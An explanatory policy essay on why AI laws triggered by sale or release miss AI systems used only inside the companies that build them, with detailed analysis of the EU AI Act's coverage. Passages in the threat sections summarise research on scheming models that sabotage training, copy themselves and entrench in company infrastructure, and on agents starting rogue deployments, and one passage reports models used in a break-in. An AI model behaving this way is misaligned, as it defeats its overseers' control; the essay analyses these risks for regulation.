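# Why laws triggered by sale or release miss AI systems used only inside the companies that build them

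## How product-safety law works and what in-house AI use is

Product-safety law makes manufacturers answer for the dangers of the products they supply to others. Much of the recent law on artificial intelligence (AI) follows this pattern, so a company's duties begin when it sells, releases or supplies an AI system. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also use those models internally, usually weeks or months before anyone outside can, and they may never release some of them. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether laws built around release cover this in-house use, and about what legislators should do if they don't.

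The dispute is mainly about the legal trigger, the event or fact that makes a duty apply. In product law, the trigger is usually a sale or some other handover.

### The product-safety model

The European Union has set out its version of the model in more detail than most jurisdictions. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* explains the common structure behind EU laws on toys, lifts, machinery, medical devices and dozens of other goods. The guide is not legally binding, but regulators and manufacturers across the EU work from it.

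The process starts with design. Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set only "essential requirements", which state what a product must achieve, and to leave the engineering detail to technical standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but a product that meets one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to show that the product meets them by other means, often with the help of an outside body.

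Next the manufacturer checks the product against the requirements. For a simple product the manufacturer's own production checks may be enough, but for a complex or risky one an independent body may have to examine the design and audit the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product conforms, and puts its name, its address and the CE mark on the goods. It must finish these steps by the time it places the product on the market. The European Commission calls that moment "the most decisive point in time" for applying these laws.

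After that point, other people take over much of the checking. National market surveillance authorities inspect goods on sale and can order a manufacturer to correct a fault. If the manufacturer doesn't, they can take the product off the market and impose penalties. Buyers also complain, and member states warn each other about dangerous goods through an alert system. A manufacturer may have to recall units that customers already own.

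Liability rules apply last, after a product has hurt someone. Under the EU's 1985 directive, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A new directive replaces it for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive's definition of a manufacturer, reproduced by the legal information service DataGuidance, includes anyone who develops or produces a product for their own use. Liability can therefore arise without a sale even in product-safety law, the field that AI law used as its template.

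Two terms from this model recur in the debate over AI. The first, "placing on the market", means making a product available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission reads this as requiring one party to offer or agree to transfer ownership, possession or some other right over a finished product to another. Gifts, loans and leases count, but stock in the maker's warehouse and pre-production units handed over for testing do not. A product that a company makes for its own use also isn't covered, unless the particular law says otherwise, as the laws on machinery and measuring instruments do.

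The second term, putting into service, means the first use of a product in the Union, by its end user, for its intended purpose. If an employer gives its employees a product to use at work, their first use counts. Only some product laws use this trigger, and they use it alongside placing on the market. It matters here because it can apply to a product that is never sold or otherwise transferred. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, adopted both terms from earlier product law.

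### Why sale makes a convenient trigger

Sellers must advertise, list or display their goods to attract customers, and officials can look at the same listings. *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a 2026 sweep in which authorities checked nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 online marketplaces. More than four in ten lacked required details. The sweep tested the information in the listings and not the goods themselves, but it shows how easily a regulator can begin, because no manufacturer had to tell it that a product existed.

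A sale also has a date, and regulators need one because requirements change. A manufacturer may make the same model of pressure cooker for ten years while regulators tighten the rules twice. Under EU law, according to the European Commission's answers to businesses, the date each individual product reaches the market determines which requirements it must meet. Without some such date, manufacturers and inspectors could not know which rules applied.

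The strongest justification concerns who bears the risk. Before a sale, the people near a dangerous prototype are mostly those building it. They know what it is, and their employer controls how they handle it. After a sale, the product is in the hands of strangers who had no say in its design and usually can't inspect it. Liability law also gives weight to this moment. The 2022 proposal for the new directive, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, lists when a product reached the market or entered service among the factors for judging whether it was defective. If the manufacturer kept control of the product after that, the relevant time is when it left the manufacturer's control.

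The trigger also has a less principled origin in trade policy. The first EU product directives were trade measures, meant to stop member states from using technical rules to keep out each other's goods, and safety became a fuller aim later. The European Commission describes "placing on the market" as traditional free-movement language. The trigger suited a law about goods crossing borders, and legislators kept it as the law's purposes widened.

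Release is the nearest equivalent of a sale for AI. Also called external deployment, it means making an AI system available to customers, partners or the public, whether paid or free. Examples include offering a free chatbot or a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Release has most of the practical advantages of sale as a legal trigger. It happens on a known day and produces signals that outsiders can observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists these signals as user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and attention from competitors.

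### What counts as in-house use

In-house use, or internal deployment, is the use of an AI system for real work only within the organisation that developed it. This definition follows *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which refers to making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization".

An AI system is in development while engineers are still training the model or building the software around it. Kwon and Casper draw the line between development and use at the point where the system becomes operational, meaning that it performs tasks and produces value for the company. A model that reviews the company's code every morning is in use, even if training continues on a newer copy.

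Pre-release testing is harder to separate from in-house use. It counts as testing if the purpose is to learn about the model rather than to get work done with it. For example, Anthropic ran a trial on virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The trial compared participants who had a version without the usual safeguards with people who had an older model's help or none. This was a test because nobody was trying to do virology for the company's benefit. But developers commonly test and use the same model in the same weeks, and their staff may find out what a model is good for by giving it their actual work. Companies' published accounts often do not separate testing from use, so any measurement of in-house use is rough.

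The third related case is an ordinary company that buys AI. A bank that installs a commercial chatbot for its staff uses AI internally in the everyday sense, but the chatbot's maker has already released it, so the maker's duties have already begun. Stix and colleagues exclude such off-the-shelf systems, along with most small specialised ones, arguing that their limited abilities make severe harm less likely.

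In-house use can also involve released models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes a developer's own use of a released model if the in-house version has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. On this view, releasing a model does not settle safety questions about its in-house use, because the version employees use can differ from the public one in ways that affect safety.

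### What developers use their own systems for

The most familiar in-house use of AI is writing software. Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code by late 2024, a figure that Stix and colleagues cite. About a year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the share at his company at roughly 90 percent. Both figures come from the companies themselves and cover only the writing of code, so people may still decide what to build and whether to accept the result. To do this work, a coding system has to be able to read the company's private code and often to change it.

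Some of that code is for building AI. Using AI systems to design, train, test or improve other AI systems is called AI research automation. A model might propose an experiment, write the program for it, run it and analyse the results. Amodei has said that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, plays an active part in designing its successor. Kwon and Casper record that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set his company the goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A successful system of this kind may be worth more to its developer as a private tool than as a product, because selling it would also speed up competitors' research.

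Developers also use models for security. Delaney and colleagues mention code review and security monitoring, and some developers have one AI system watch another. A model used this way is part of the company's safeguards, so a fault in it could hide faults elsewhere.

Ranking and data analysis look more like conventional business. A company with a large platform can use a model to sort posts, moderate content or study how users behave. Elon Musk wrote that Grok, the model made by his company xAI, would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to match users with material they would find interesting. He was describing a plan, and Grok is also a public product. But the ranking would still be essentially an in-house use, because the millions of people who saw its effects in their feeds would not be supplied with the system itself.

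### How in-house versions differ from released ones

Before releasing a model, a developer normally trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds content filters and limits on use. Employees may work with a version that has fewer of these safeguards. The extreme case is a "helpful-only" model, which tries to comply with any request. Developers keep such versions for ordinary reasons. A researcher studying biological misuse, for example, needs to know what the model can do when it does not refuse. Kwon and Casper describe helpful-only models as tools for research and development generally. Delaney and colleagues cite narrower examples from Anthropic's own documents, which mostly concern safety evaluations. Neither account makes clear how often staff use unrestricted versions for everyday work.

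Differences in access probably matter more than differences in refusals. A customer reaches a released model through a defined interface, with limited permissions, and the developer meters and logs the traffic. Inside the company a model may have permission to

- read private source code and write to experimental code,
- start training runs, the long computations that produce new models,
- call on other AI systems and combine their work.

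Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite a system's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. An outside user who talks a chatbot into misbehaving generally gets a bad answer, but the same misbehaviour by a model that can launch training runs could alter the company's next model. Kwon and Casper's list covers what in-house systems can have, not what any one company has granted.

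### The gap between in-house use and release

The best-known early case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after about six months of in-house use and safety testing. The period of real work may have been shorter, since the six months cover both activities. Delaney and colleagues believe that the gap between in-house use and release has since narrowed, and point to GPT-5, which outside evaluators had for three weeks before its release in 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend because, as they acknowledge, OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer.

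The dates are firmer for Claude Mythos Preview. An early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Only selected partners received it, for cybersecurity work, because Anthropic judged that general access would help attackers find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Delaney and colleagues record that, in late April, the company had no plan to offer the model for general commercial use, so the six-week gap between internal and external access applies only to those partners.

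Gaps like these end when the developer decides to release the system, and nothing obliges it to. In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected that a growing number of systems, especially the most capable ones, would stay in-house, possibly for as long as they were in use. A system kept in-house that long would have no release date to count from.

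## The case that a market trigger must miss in-house systems

If a duty begins when a company sells or releases a system, it never begins for a system the company uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper compared the main AI laws and bills of 2025 in the European Union and the United States, and found weaknesses in how all of them handle in-house use, including two state laws that mention it expressly. They trace these weaknesses to "inherited assumptions from product-market regulation". If they are right, adding the words "internal use" to a statute modelled on product law may still leave oversight poor, because the rest of the statute was written for products.

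### The assumptions behind the trigger

Product law assumes that development ends before use begins. A toymaker finishes the design, checks it and then sells the toy, so an inspector can tell which stage the toy has reached. AI developers often use a model while they are still making it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview "during the later stages of its development". It also quotes OpenAI, whose researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Codex was both a research project and a working tool, so it is unclear how a law that exempts research but regulates use would apply to it. Use may also have no single start date. Staff try a model on one task, then on several, then give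 it more permissions, and some months later they can't easily work without it.

Product law also assumes that the danger comes from customers' use. Tests before sale suit a car or a toy because the person most at risk is the buyer or the buyer's child. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains why this reasoning doesn't carry over to AI. It lists three dangers that exist before release: thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it in secret, and the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. These dangers extend well beyond the company's staff, which weakens the main justification for waiting until sale. METR still considers testing before release necessary, because outsiders can misuse a released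 model for cybercrime or weapons, but it objects to treating such testing as enough.

Theft may be a greater danger for in-house models than for public ones. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), argue that in-house systems may be well ahead of anything on the market in cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI research, which makes them attractive to hostile governments. They also think the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop such attackers. Kwon and Casper give competition as one reason for weak security. Isolated computers and strict access controls cost money and slow work down, and a company that waits until they are in place may fall behind its rivals.

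Product certification also assumes stability, because an inspector who certifies a product expects the next unit off the line to match it. Released AI systems have some stability because businesses that build software on a model want it to behave next month as it does today. Inside the developer, engineers can train the model further on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or split it into variants for different teams. If one model calls on others and rewrites the code they all depend on, an inspector might struggle to say where the system ends. Kwon and Casper argue that in-house systems may therefore change faster than released ones. They infer this from incentives and do not measure it, and developers update released models too, so the difference is one of degree.

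Finally, regulators rely on the market to find out which systems exist. In-house use involves no listings, customers or outside reviewers, so whatever regulators learn comes from the company, unless an employee speaks up. Releasing a model only partly solves this, because outsiders learn that it exists but not what its developer uses it for, which may include sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as in-house if it does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, whether or not it is also on sale.

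### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper group the resulting problems into three gaps: unclear scope, one-off checks on systems that keep changing, and missing information.

A law can leave a system outside its scope in several ways. It may exempt research and development without saying where research stops, or define deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. It may also cover in-house use only above a vague threshold. The California and New York laws, for example, refer to using a model "extensively" without defining the word. A developer could take that to mean hours of use, the number of connected systems or the company's dependence on the results, and coverage would start on a different date under each reading.

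A one-off check becomes more outdated as the system changes over the following months. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further every day and connecting it to new tools and workflows. By March the system may have abilities that the January assessment did not cover. If the law requires a new assessment only after a material change, and the company decides what is material, the company can treat each daily change as too small to count. A fixed schedule removes that discretion. But the quarterly reports under the state laws contain summaries of the company's risk assessments, without the underlying test results, and the system may have changed again before an official reads them.

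Legislators have tried several remedies for missing information, and Kwon and Casper find a weakness in each. Incident reports reveal failures but not the normal operations that came before them. Whistleblowers have to recognise a problem, understand its legal significance and risk their careers. Regular summaries give officials advance warning but no independent way to check what the company wrote. The power to demand code and test results would provide the most detail, but officials have to know what to ask for and whom to ask.

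This creates a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes jurisdiction over an activity, then compels disclosure, then assesses compliance and enforces the law. For a purely in-house system, jurisdiction may depend on how much computing power went into training, what the system can do and how staff use it. The developer holds those facts, and the regulator can't compel their disclosure until it has established jurisdiction. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a proposed US federal law. Under it, a company could run a powerful in-house system for years, in breach of its duty to take part in government evaluations, and officials would have no way to find out unless an employee told them or the company released the system.

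This circular problem is worst when officials have never heard of the company. It is less severe for well-known developers, since a regulator can write to OpenAI without first having to discover it. A registration rule, which New York has adopted, helps officials find the obscure ones. But registration doesn't reveal which systems a company runs in-house or how capable they are, so officials still don't know which systems to ask about.

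### Stix and colleagues' two threats

These gaps matter because in-house systems might cause harm. Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, describe two ways this could happen.

The first is loss of control, which could happen without the developer selling or releasing a model. A developer automates AI research by using its best model to help build a better one, then using the new model to help build the next, and so on. Each round could speed up development and make it harder for staff to follow. The danger is greatest if one of the models is a "schemer", a system that covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to work normally. A schemer with access to the training process could change how the company trains the next model, create hidden copies of itself and establish itself across the company's infrastructure until people could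 no longer remove it.

The other threat, uncontrolled power accumulation, doesn't require a misbehaving model. If the same loop works as intended, a company could gain great economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. Stix and colleagues think that, without checks inside the company, a small group or even one person could use its systems to mount a coup. A test before release would not prevent this, because the people with access would have no reason to release the system.

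Both are scenarios, but there is some evidence for the early steps. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. This suggests that the feedback loop has begun, although research isn't four times faster, because experiments still need computing time.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers more direct evidence on loss of control. It assessed AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, though METR expected that to change substantially in the coming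 months. The report did not assess whether a company's leaders might misuse the agents.

Kwon and Casper give another reason for outsiders to care about in-house use, even if every released model is safe. They describe it as "upstream" of release, because the models a company uses for research today affect which products it can offer later, and how soon. Faults in those models could also reach later products. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised in-house model could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the data the company uses to train a successor.

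A regulator who checks every model at release will examine a successor that an in-house model helped build, and can catch faults that show up in testing. The check is less reliable for concealed faults, particularly if the developer used the same in-house model to help design the tests, and it doesn't happen at all if the developer keeps the successor in-house too. The in-house model's effect on a release also depends on how much of the work it did. A model used only to tidy documentation has little effect on what customers receive.

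### A worked example

Suppose a simple product-safety law imposes duties only once a maker supplies a product to someone else. A company finishes training a model in January. From February, its staff use the model to write training code, the software that will produce the company's next model. Engineers alter the model every week, and the company never releases it.

The developer owes no pre-market checks because it has no market date. Even if it compiled a technical file in January as a precaution, engineers would have changed the model about twenty times by the end of June. The file may also address the wrong danger, because product requirements often focus on the user's safety. The users here are programmers, who are in no particular danger from reading code. The more serious risk comes from what the code does when it runs and from the model it helps to train.

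When a company uses a model only in-house, market surveillance officers have nothing to inspect. They can't find the model in an online listing, buy a sample or receive an alert from colleagues abroad who have seen it on sale. They might read about it in a newspaper, but their powers cover only products on the market.

Complaints would work a little better. The model's only users are employees, who would normally report a fault to a manager rather than the regulator. But suppose the model writes a subtle error into its successor's training code, and the company sells that successor months later. Customers might complain about the successor, and the regulator could then order the company to correct it. The in-house model would stay in use because neither the customers nor the regulator would know it existed.

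Recall fits most oddly, because manufacturers recall products that have left their hands, and this developer still holds every copy. The company could stop all use of the model at once, which no carmaker can do with its cars, but the law doesn't let anyone outside the company order it to. Stopping would not remove every danger. METR notes that a developer can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but a thief can still steal the stored copy. The training code the model has written since February would also remain in the company's software, as would any successor that code had helped produce.

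### Which failures come from the trigger

In the example, all four tools fail because the developer's duties never began. A legislature could change that by adding one sentence under which duties also begin when a company first uses a model for its own work. Some product laws already have such a trigger, called "putting into service". So a law whose only trigger is a market trigger must miss in-house systems, but product-style laws can have more than one trigger.

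Stix and colleagues found support for this when they surveyed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In many of them, a court could read "deploy" to cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly include a developer's in-house use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls the EU law's coverage of in-house use an open question. Such doubts come from faulty drafting, and an amendment could settle them either way, so unclear scope is the easiest of the three gaps to close.

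Even a well-drafted law needs an event to start the duties, though, and in-house use doesn't supply an obvious one. Kwon and Casper discuss two kinds of substitute. A law could go by function, applying once a system does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. In the example, that would catch the model in February or soon after, but only the developer would know the date. Alternatively, duties could begin once the company has used a set amount of computing power to run the model. Officials could verify that more easily, but it is a cruder guide to risk. A model that summarises meetings for thousands of employees might reach the threshold months before one that writes training code for ten.

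One-off checks are less tied to sale than Kwon and Casper's account implies. A law can require repeated assessment whatever its trigger, and much depends on which versions it requires the developer to compare. The developer in the example may never find a material change if it compares each version with the previous week's. If the law instead requires a comparison with the last version assessed, small changes add up until the developer has to assess the model again. The developer could still argue about what counts as material, but it could no longer dismiss the changes one at a time.

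Without a release to set the date of the check, legislators have to choose one. METR's 2026 exercise suggests this is workable. It assessed whole companies rather than particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically rather than at launches. But the companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

Missing information is the hardest gap to close because it comes from the absence of a market, not the wording of the trigger. Even a law that clearly covered in-house use would leave officials dependent on the developer's account. But drafters can place the duty on the company instead of the model, so that it applies even to models officials don't know exist. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) proposes such a duty for California. Frontier developers would have to report qualifying incidents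 involving any of their general-purpose models, whether released, in-house or still in training.

Regulators would still need a way to check the reports. Kwon and Casper think this may be possible, since regulators in other high-risk fields inspect confidential information without making it public. They also say that existing AI rules could be extended to in-house use without starting from scratch. Their case is therefore less absolute than their language about structural gaps might suggest.

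A new trigger would not change what the duties require, either. Testing whether a chatbot refuses a stranger's request for weapons advice reveals little about whether a coding model will tamper with a training run, so legislators would also have to write requirements that address tampering. Timing would remain a problem too. If duties began with in-house use, the developer in the example would have none until February, although thieves could have stolen the finished model in January.

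## The case that EU law already covers in-house systems

The EU AI Act applies to AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service, including for their own staff. But most of the duties that would matter to a frontier developer are in the Act's separate rules for AI models, and lawyers disagree about whether in-house use can trigger those rules.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act explains the difference between an AI model and an AI system. A model is a component, and it becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article. Their legal status matters here because the case for covering in-house models depends on one sentence in Recital 97.

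### Pistillo's argument

Pistillo regards the question as open but has made a detailed case that the Act covers in-house use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the argument. A later version is a chapter of the Cambridge Commentary. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes the work as the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

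The argument starts with Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems". Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer (an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority) or for the provider's own use in the Union. So a developer that gives its staff in the EU a coding assistant has put an AI system into service.

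The argument then extends coverage from the system to the model inside it. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Frontier developers seldom use a model on its own for real work. To write code or run experiments, a model needs an interface, tools and permissions, and adding these makes it part of a system. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers most general-purpose models used in-house from the day the surrounding system goes into service. Only a model not yet built into a working system would stay outside the Act until release.

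Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered in-house systems in general but not general-purpose models or the systems built on them, it would apply to a modest tool built on a specialised model but miss the company's most capable systems. This anomaly is a fair objection to excluding the whole system. But it is much smaller if an opponent accepts that the system is in scope and denies only that the separate model duties apply.

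Pistillo also suggests, less convincingly, that "placing on the market" could mean any supply for use in a business, including the provider's own. As Pistillo acknowledges, this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. It also conflicts with the European Commission's general view that placing a product on the market involves a transfer to someone else.

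Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may fall under the Act and that companies can't assume otherwise. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš took up the question after OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves without human help, because that work often happens in-house.

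### The reading that leaves in-house models out

The opposing reading begins with the same sentence of Article 2, which mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. The natural inference is that legislators deliberately left out putting into service for models, so in-house use of a model doesn't trigger the model duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the EU AI Act in 2026, left this wording in Article 2(1) unchanged.

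The definition of a general-purpose AI model supports the same conclusion, because Article 3(63) excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. A developer could argue that a model that helps engineers build the next one is used for research and development. If so, it isn't legally a general-purpose AI model until the company releases it.

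Pistillo's argument implies that the exception ends once the model is built into a working system, because that already places it on the market. But this assumes the point in dispute. Recital 97 provides a stronger argument because it limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities. That limit would count against a developer whose model also reviews contracts or answers support requests, though it would be less useful against one that keeps a model strictly for research.

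The sentence directly after the one about building models into systems is harder to reconcile with Pistillo's argument. It says the model duties should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exemption limits the previous sentence. If so, a company could place a model on the market in the recital's sense, by building it into an in-house system, and still have none of the model duties. Pistillo quotes the exemption in a footnote to the discussion of general-purpose models but doesn't answer it there.

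Yet the exemption also counts against the broadest opposing reading, that in-house use never amounts to placing a model on the market. If that were so, the legislators would not have needed to exempt some kinds of in-house use.

The recital also says that the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk (risks on the scale of whole markets or societies), "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. "Always" could mean that the exemption doesn't apply to these models, in which case the law would cover most of what frontier developers use in-house. It could also be a reminder that these models keep their duties when a company builds them into a product, with "relevant" meaning only the duties that apply anyway. The order of the sentences favours the first reading, since this one comes immediately after the exemption. But Article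 2 makes no special provision for models with systemic risk, and a recital can't add one.

### The Commission's guidelines and the law firms' advice

The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the model rules, so its reading of them carries weight. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways to place a model on the market. Most are forms of release, such as downloads, programming interfaces and chatbots. The last covers a model that a company uses for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third ..." or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

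The Commission in effect treats a model that doesn't qualify for the recital's exemption as covered by the Act. But failing to qualify for an exemption doesn't prove that a duty exists, because Article 2 must cover the model first. The Commission also repeats the rule about building a model into a system put into service, without explaining how that rule fits with the exemption. A developer with a purely internal coding model could therefore find support in the same document for saying that the Act covers the model or that it doesn't.

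The guidelines don't bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the European Commission says each case needs its own assessment. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and the law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, says they create a de facto standard for compliance.

Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, gives a simpler answer to whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model used only internally: "Generally, no." That answer is subject to the recital's two conditions, which the guide illustrates with two companies. In the first example, staff at a financial technology firm use its model to produce investment recommendations. Clients never use the model themselves, but it is essential to the service and influences what happens to them,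 so the firm has to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The second company's model helps employees draft internal reports and summarise work, and the Act doesn't apply to it.

This is sensible advice for most companies. It is less reassuring for a frontier developer, because neither example involves a model with systemic risk, and Weil doesn't discuss the sentence saying that the duties should "always" apply to such models.

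Much also depends on the word "essential", which the Act doesn't define. If it means that the company could not provide its product without the model, a coding model isn't essential in its first week, because engineers managed without it the week before. It is harder to argue that the model isn't essential once AI writes most of a company's code, as it does at Anthropic. A narrower meaning would cover a process only if its results go straight into the service customers receive, as the investment recommendations do. A model that builds the next model would then fall outside the Act, however much the company relied on it.

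### The research exclusions

Even if in-house use can trigger the Act, two exclusions for research might take it out again.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads the exclusion as ending when staff start using the system for their work. If only release ends the exclusion for models, a model would stay excluded for as long as it is used only in-house.

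When one model helps to build another, the exclusion is assessed separately for each. The successor is still in development, so work on it remains excluded. The model doing the work is already in use, and using it for research doesn't return it to the development stage.

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems and models that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary protection of Article 2(8). That protection ends once the provider puts the resulting system into service or places it on the market. Without this distinction, all AI research might count as scientific, and a developer could keep its most sensitive in-house systems outside the Act permanently.

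The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves the way a company makes it, and can take place at full production scale.

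Apollo Research gives examples of AI work that would count as scientific by this analogy. Researchers sometimes train a "model organism", a model with a deliberately induced fault such as deceptiveness, to study the fault safely. They also build models for interpretability research, the study of how models compute their answers. Pistillo would class work as product-oriented if it produced a training method that fixes weaknesses in current systems or a way to make better use of the company's chips. A general coding model that helps to build a commercial successor doesn't qualify as scientific, both because its developer didn't train it only for science and because the work leads to a product.

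The analogy has limits. Scale is a poor guide to whether work is scientific, as the Large Hadron Collider shows. In EU data protection law, scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work, and a court that followed that definition would exclude more than Pistillo does. The same discovery can also be both kinds at once, if a company publishes a new training method and then uses it in its next product.

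Article 2(6) exempts only systems or models whose "sole" purpose is scientific research and development, and frontier developers rarely build a large general-purpose model for one purpose. Many of these cases can therefore be settled without defining science. But because the exemption covers systems "or" models, a developer might build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and argue that the system's purpose is enough to qualify.

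### What duties would follow

Being in scope often changes little for an AI system. The Act applies its heavy duties only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, and ordinary software development isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The developer of an in-house coding assistant would have to respect the Act's bans on certain practices and, in some situations, tell people they were dealing with an AI. It would not have to find out whether the assistant might sabotage a training run. Some in-house systems, such as those that monitor and evaluate employees' performance, are high-risk, but the Act regulates them to protect workers.

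The model rules demand more, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's guide to these rules, says these requirements apply throughout the model's life. The duty to inform other companies serves no purpose if no other company uses the model. The public summary could matter more, because publishing one for an in-house model would reveal that the model exists.

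The duties that best match the dangers of in-house use apply to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. These duties could cover theft of a model and sabotage by it.

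They also apply before release. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main computation that gives the model its general abilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the run starts. Notification can therefore be due months before release.

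The same view of the lifecycle could bring some in-house models under EU law even if the dispute over Recital 97 remains unsettled. The Commission treats everything a provider later develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a provider releases one version in the EU and keeps another, with better tools and fewer safeguards, for its staff, the two would count as one model already on the market. The provider would then have to assess the in-house version's risks too. It could avoid this by building the in-house model from a new pre-training run and never releasing any version of it.

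The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code, sets out in detail how companies can meet these duties. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the Code also informs how the Commission judges companies that haven't signed it.

Some of the Code's measures apply throughout a model's lifecycle. Signatories carry out lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, keep the model secure, and track serious incidents. They must also assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four such responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have adequate staff, money, information and computing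 power.

Other measures depend on market placement. Before placing a model on the market, signatories must complete a full assessment of its systemic risks and write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The dispute over scope therefore affects when this assessment, the most thorough check, is due. If first in-house use in the EU counts as market placement, the developer must finish the assessment before its staff there start using the model. If only release counts, the assessment can wait until release, and it might never be due for a model that stays in-house. For Claude Mythos Preview, the difference would have been six weeks, assuming that staff in the EU had access from the first day.

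Once a Model Report is due, it must cover in-house use. Signatories describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Practice may lag behind, though. GovAI finds that evaluations of biological risks have largely focused on standard external deployment and given less consistent attention to other settings.

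### Three test cases

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends on its territorial limits as well as its definitions. It covers foreign providers that place models on the Union market or put systems into service in the Union, and deployers located in the Union. Under Article 2(1)(c), it also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output "is used in the Union".

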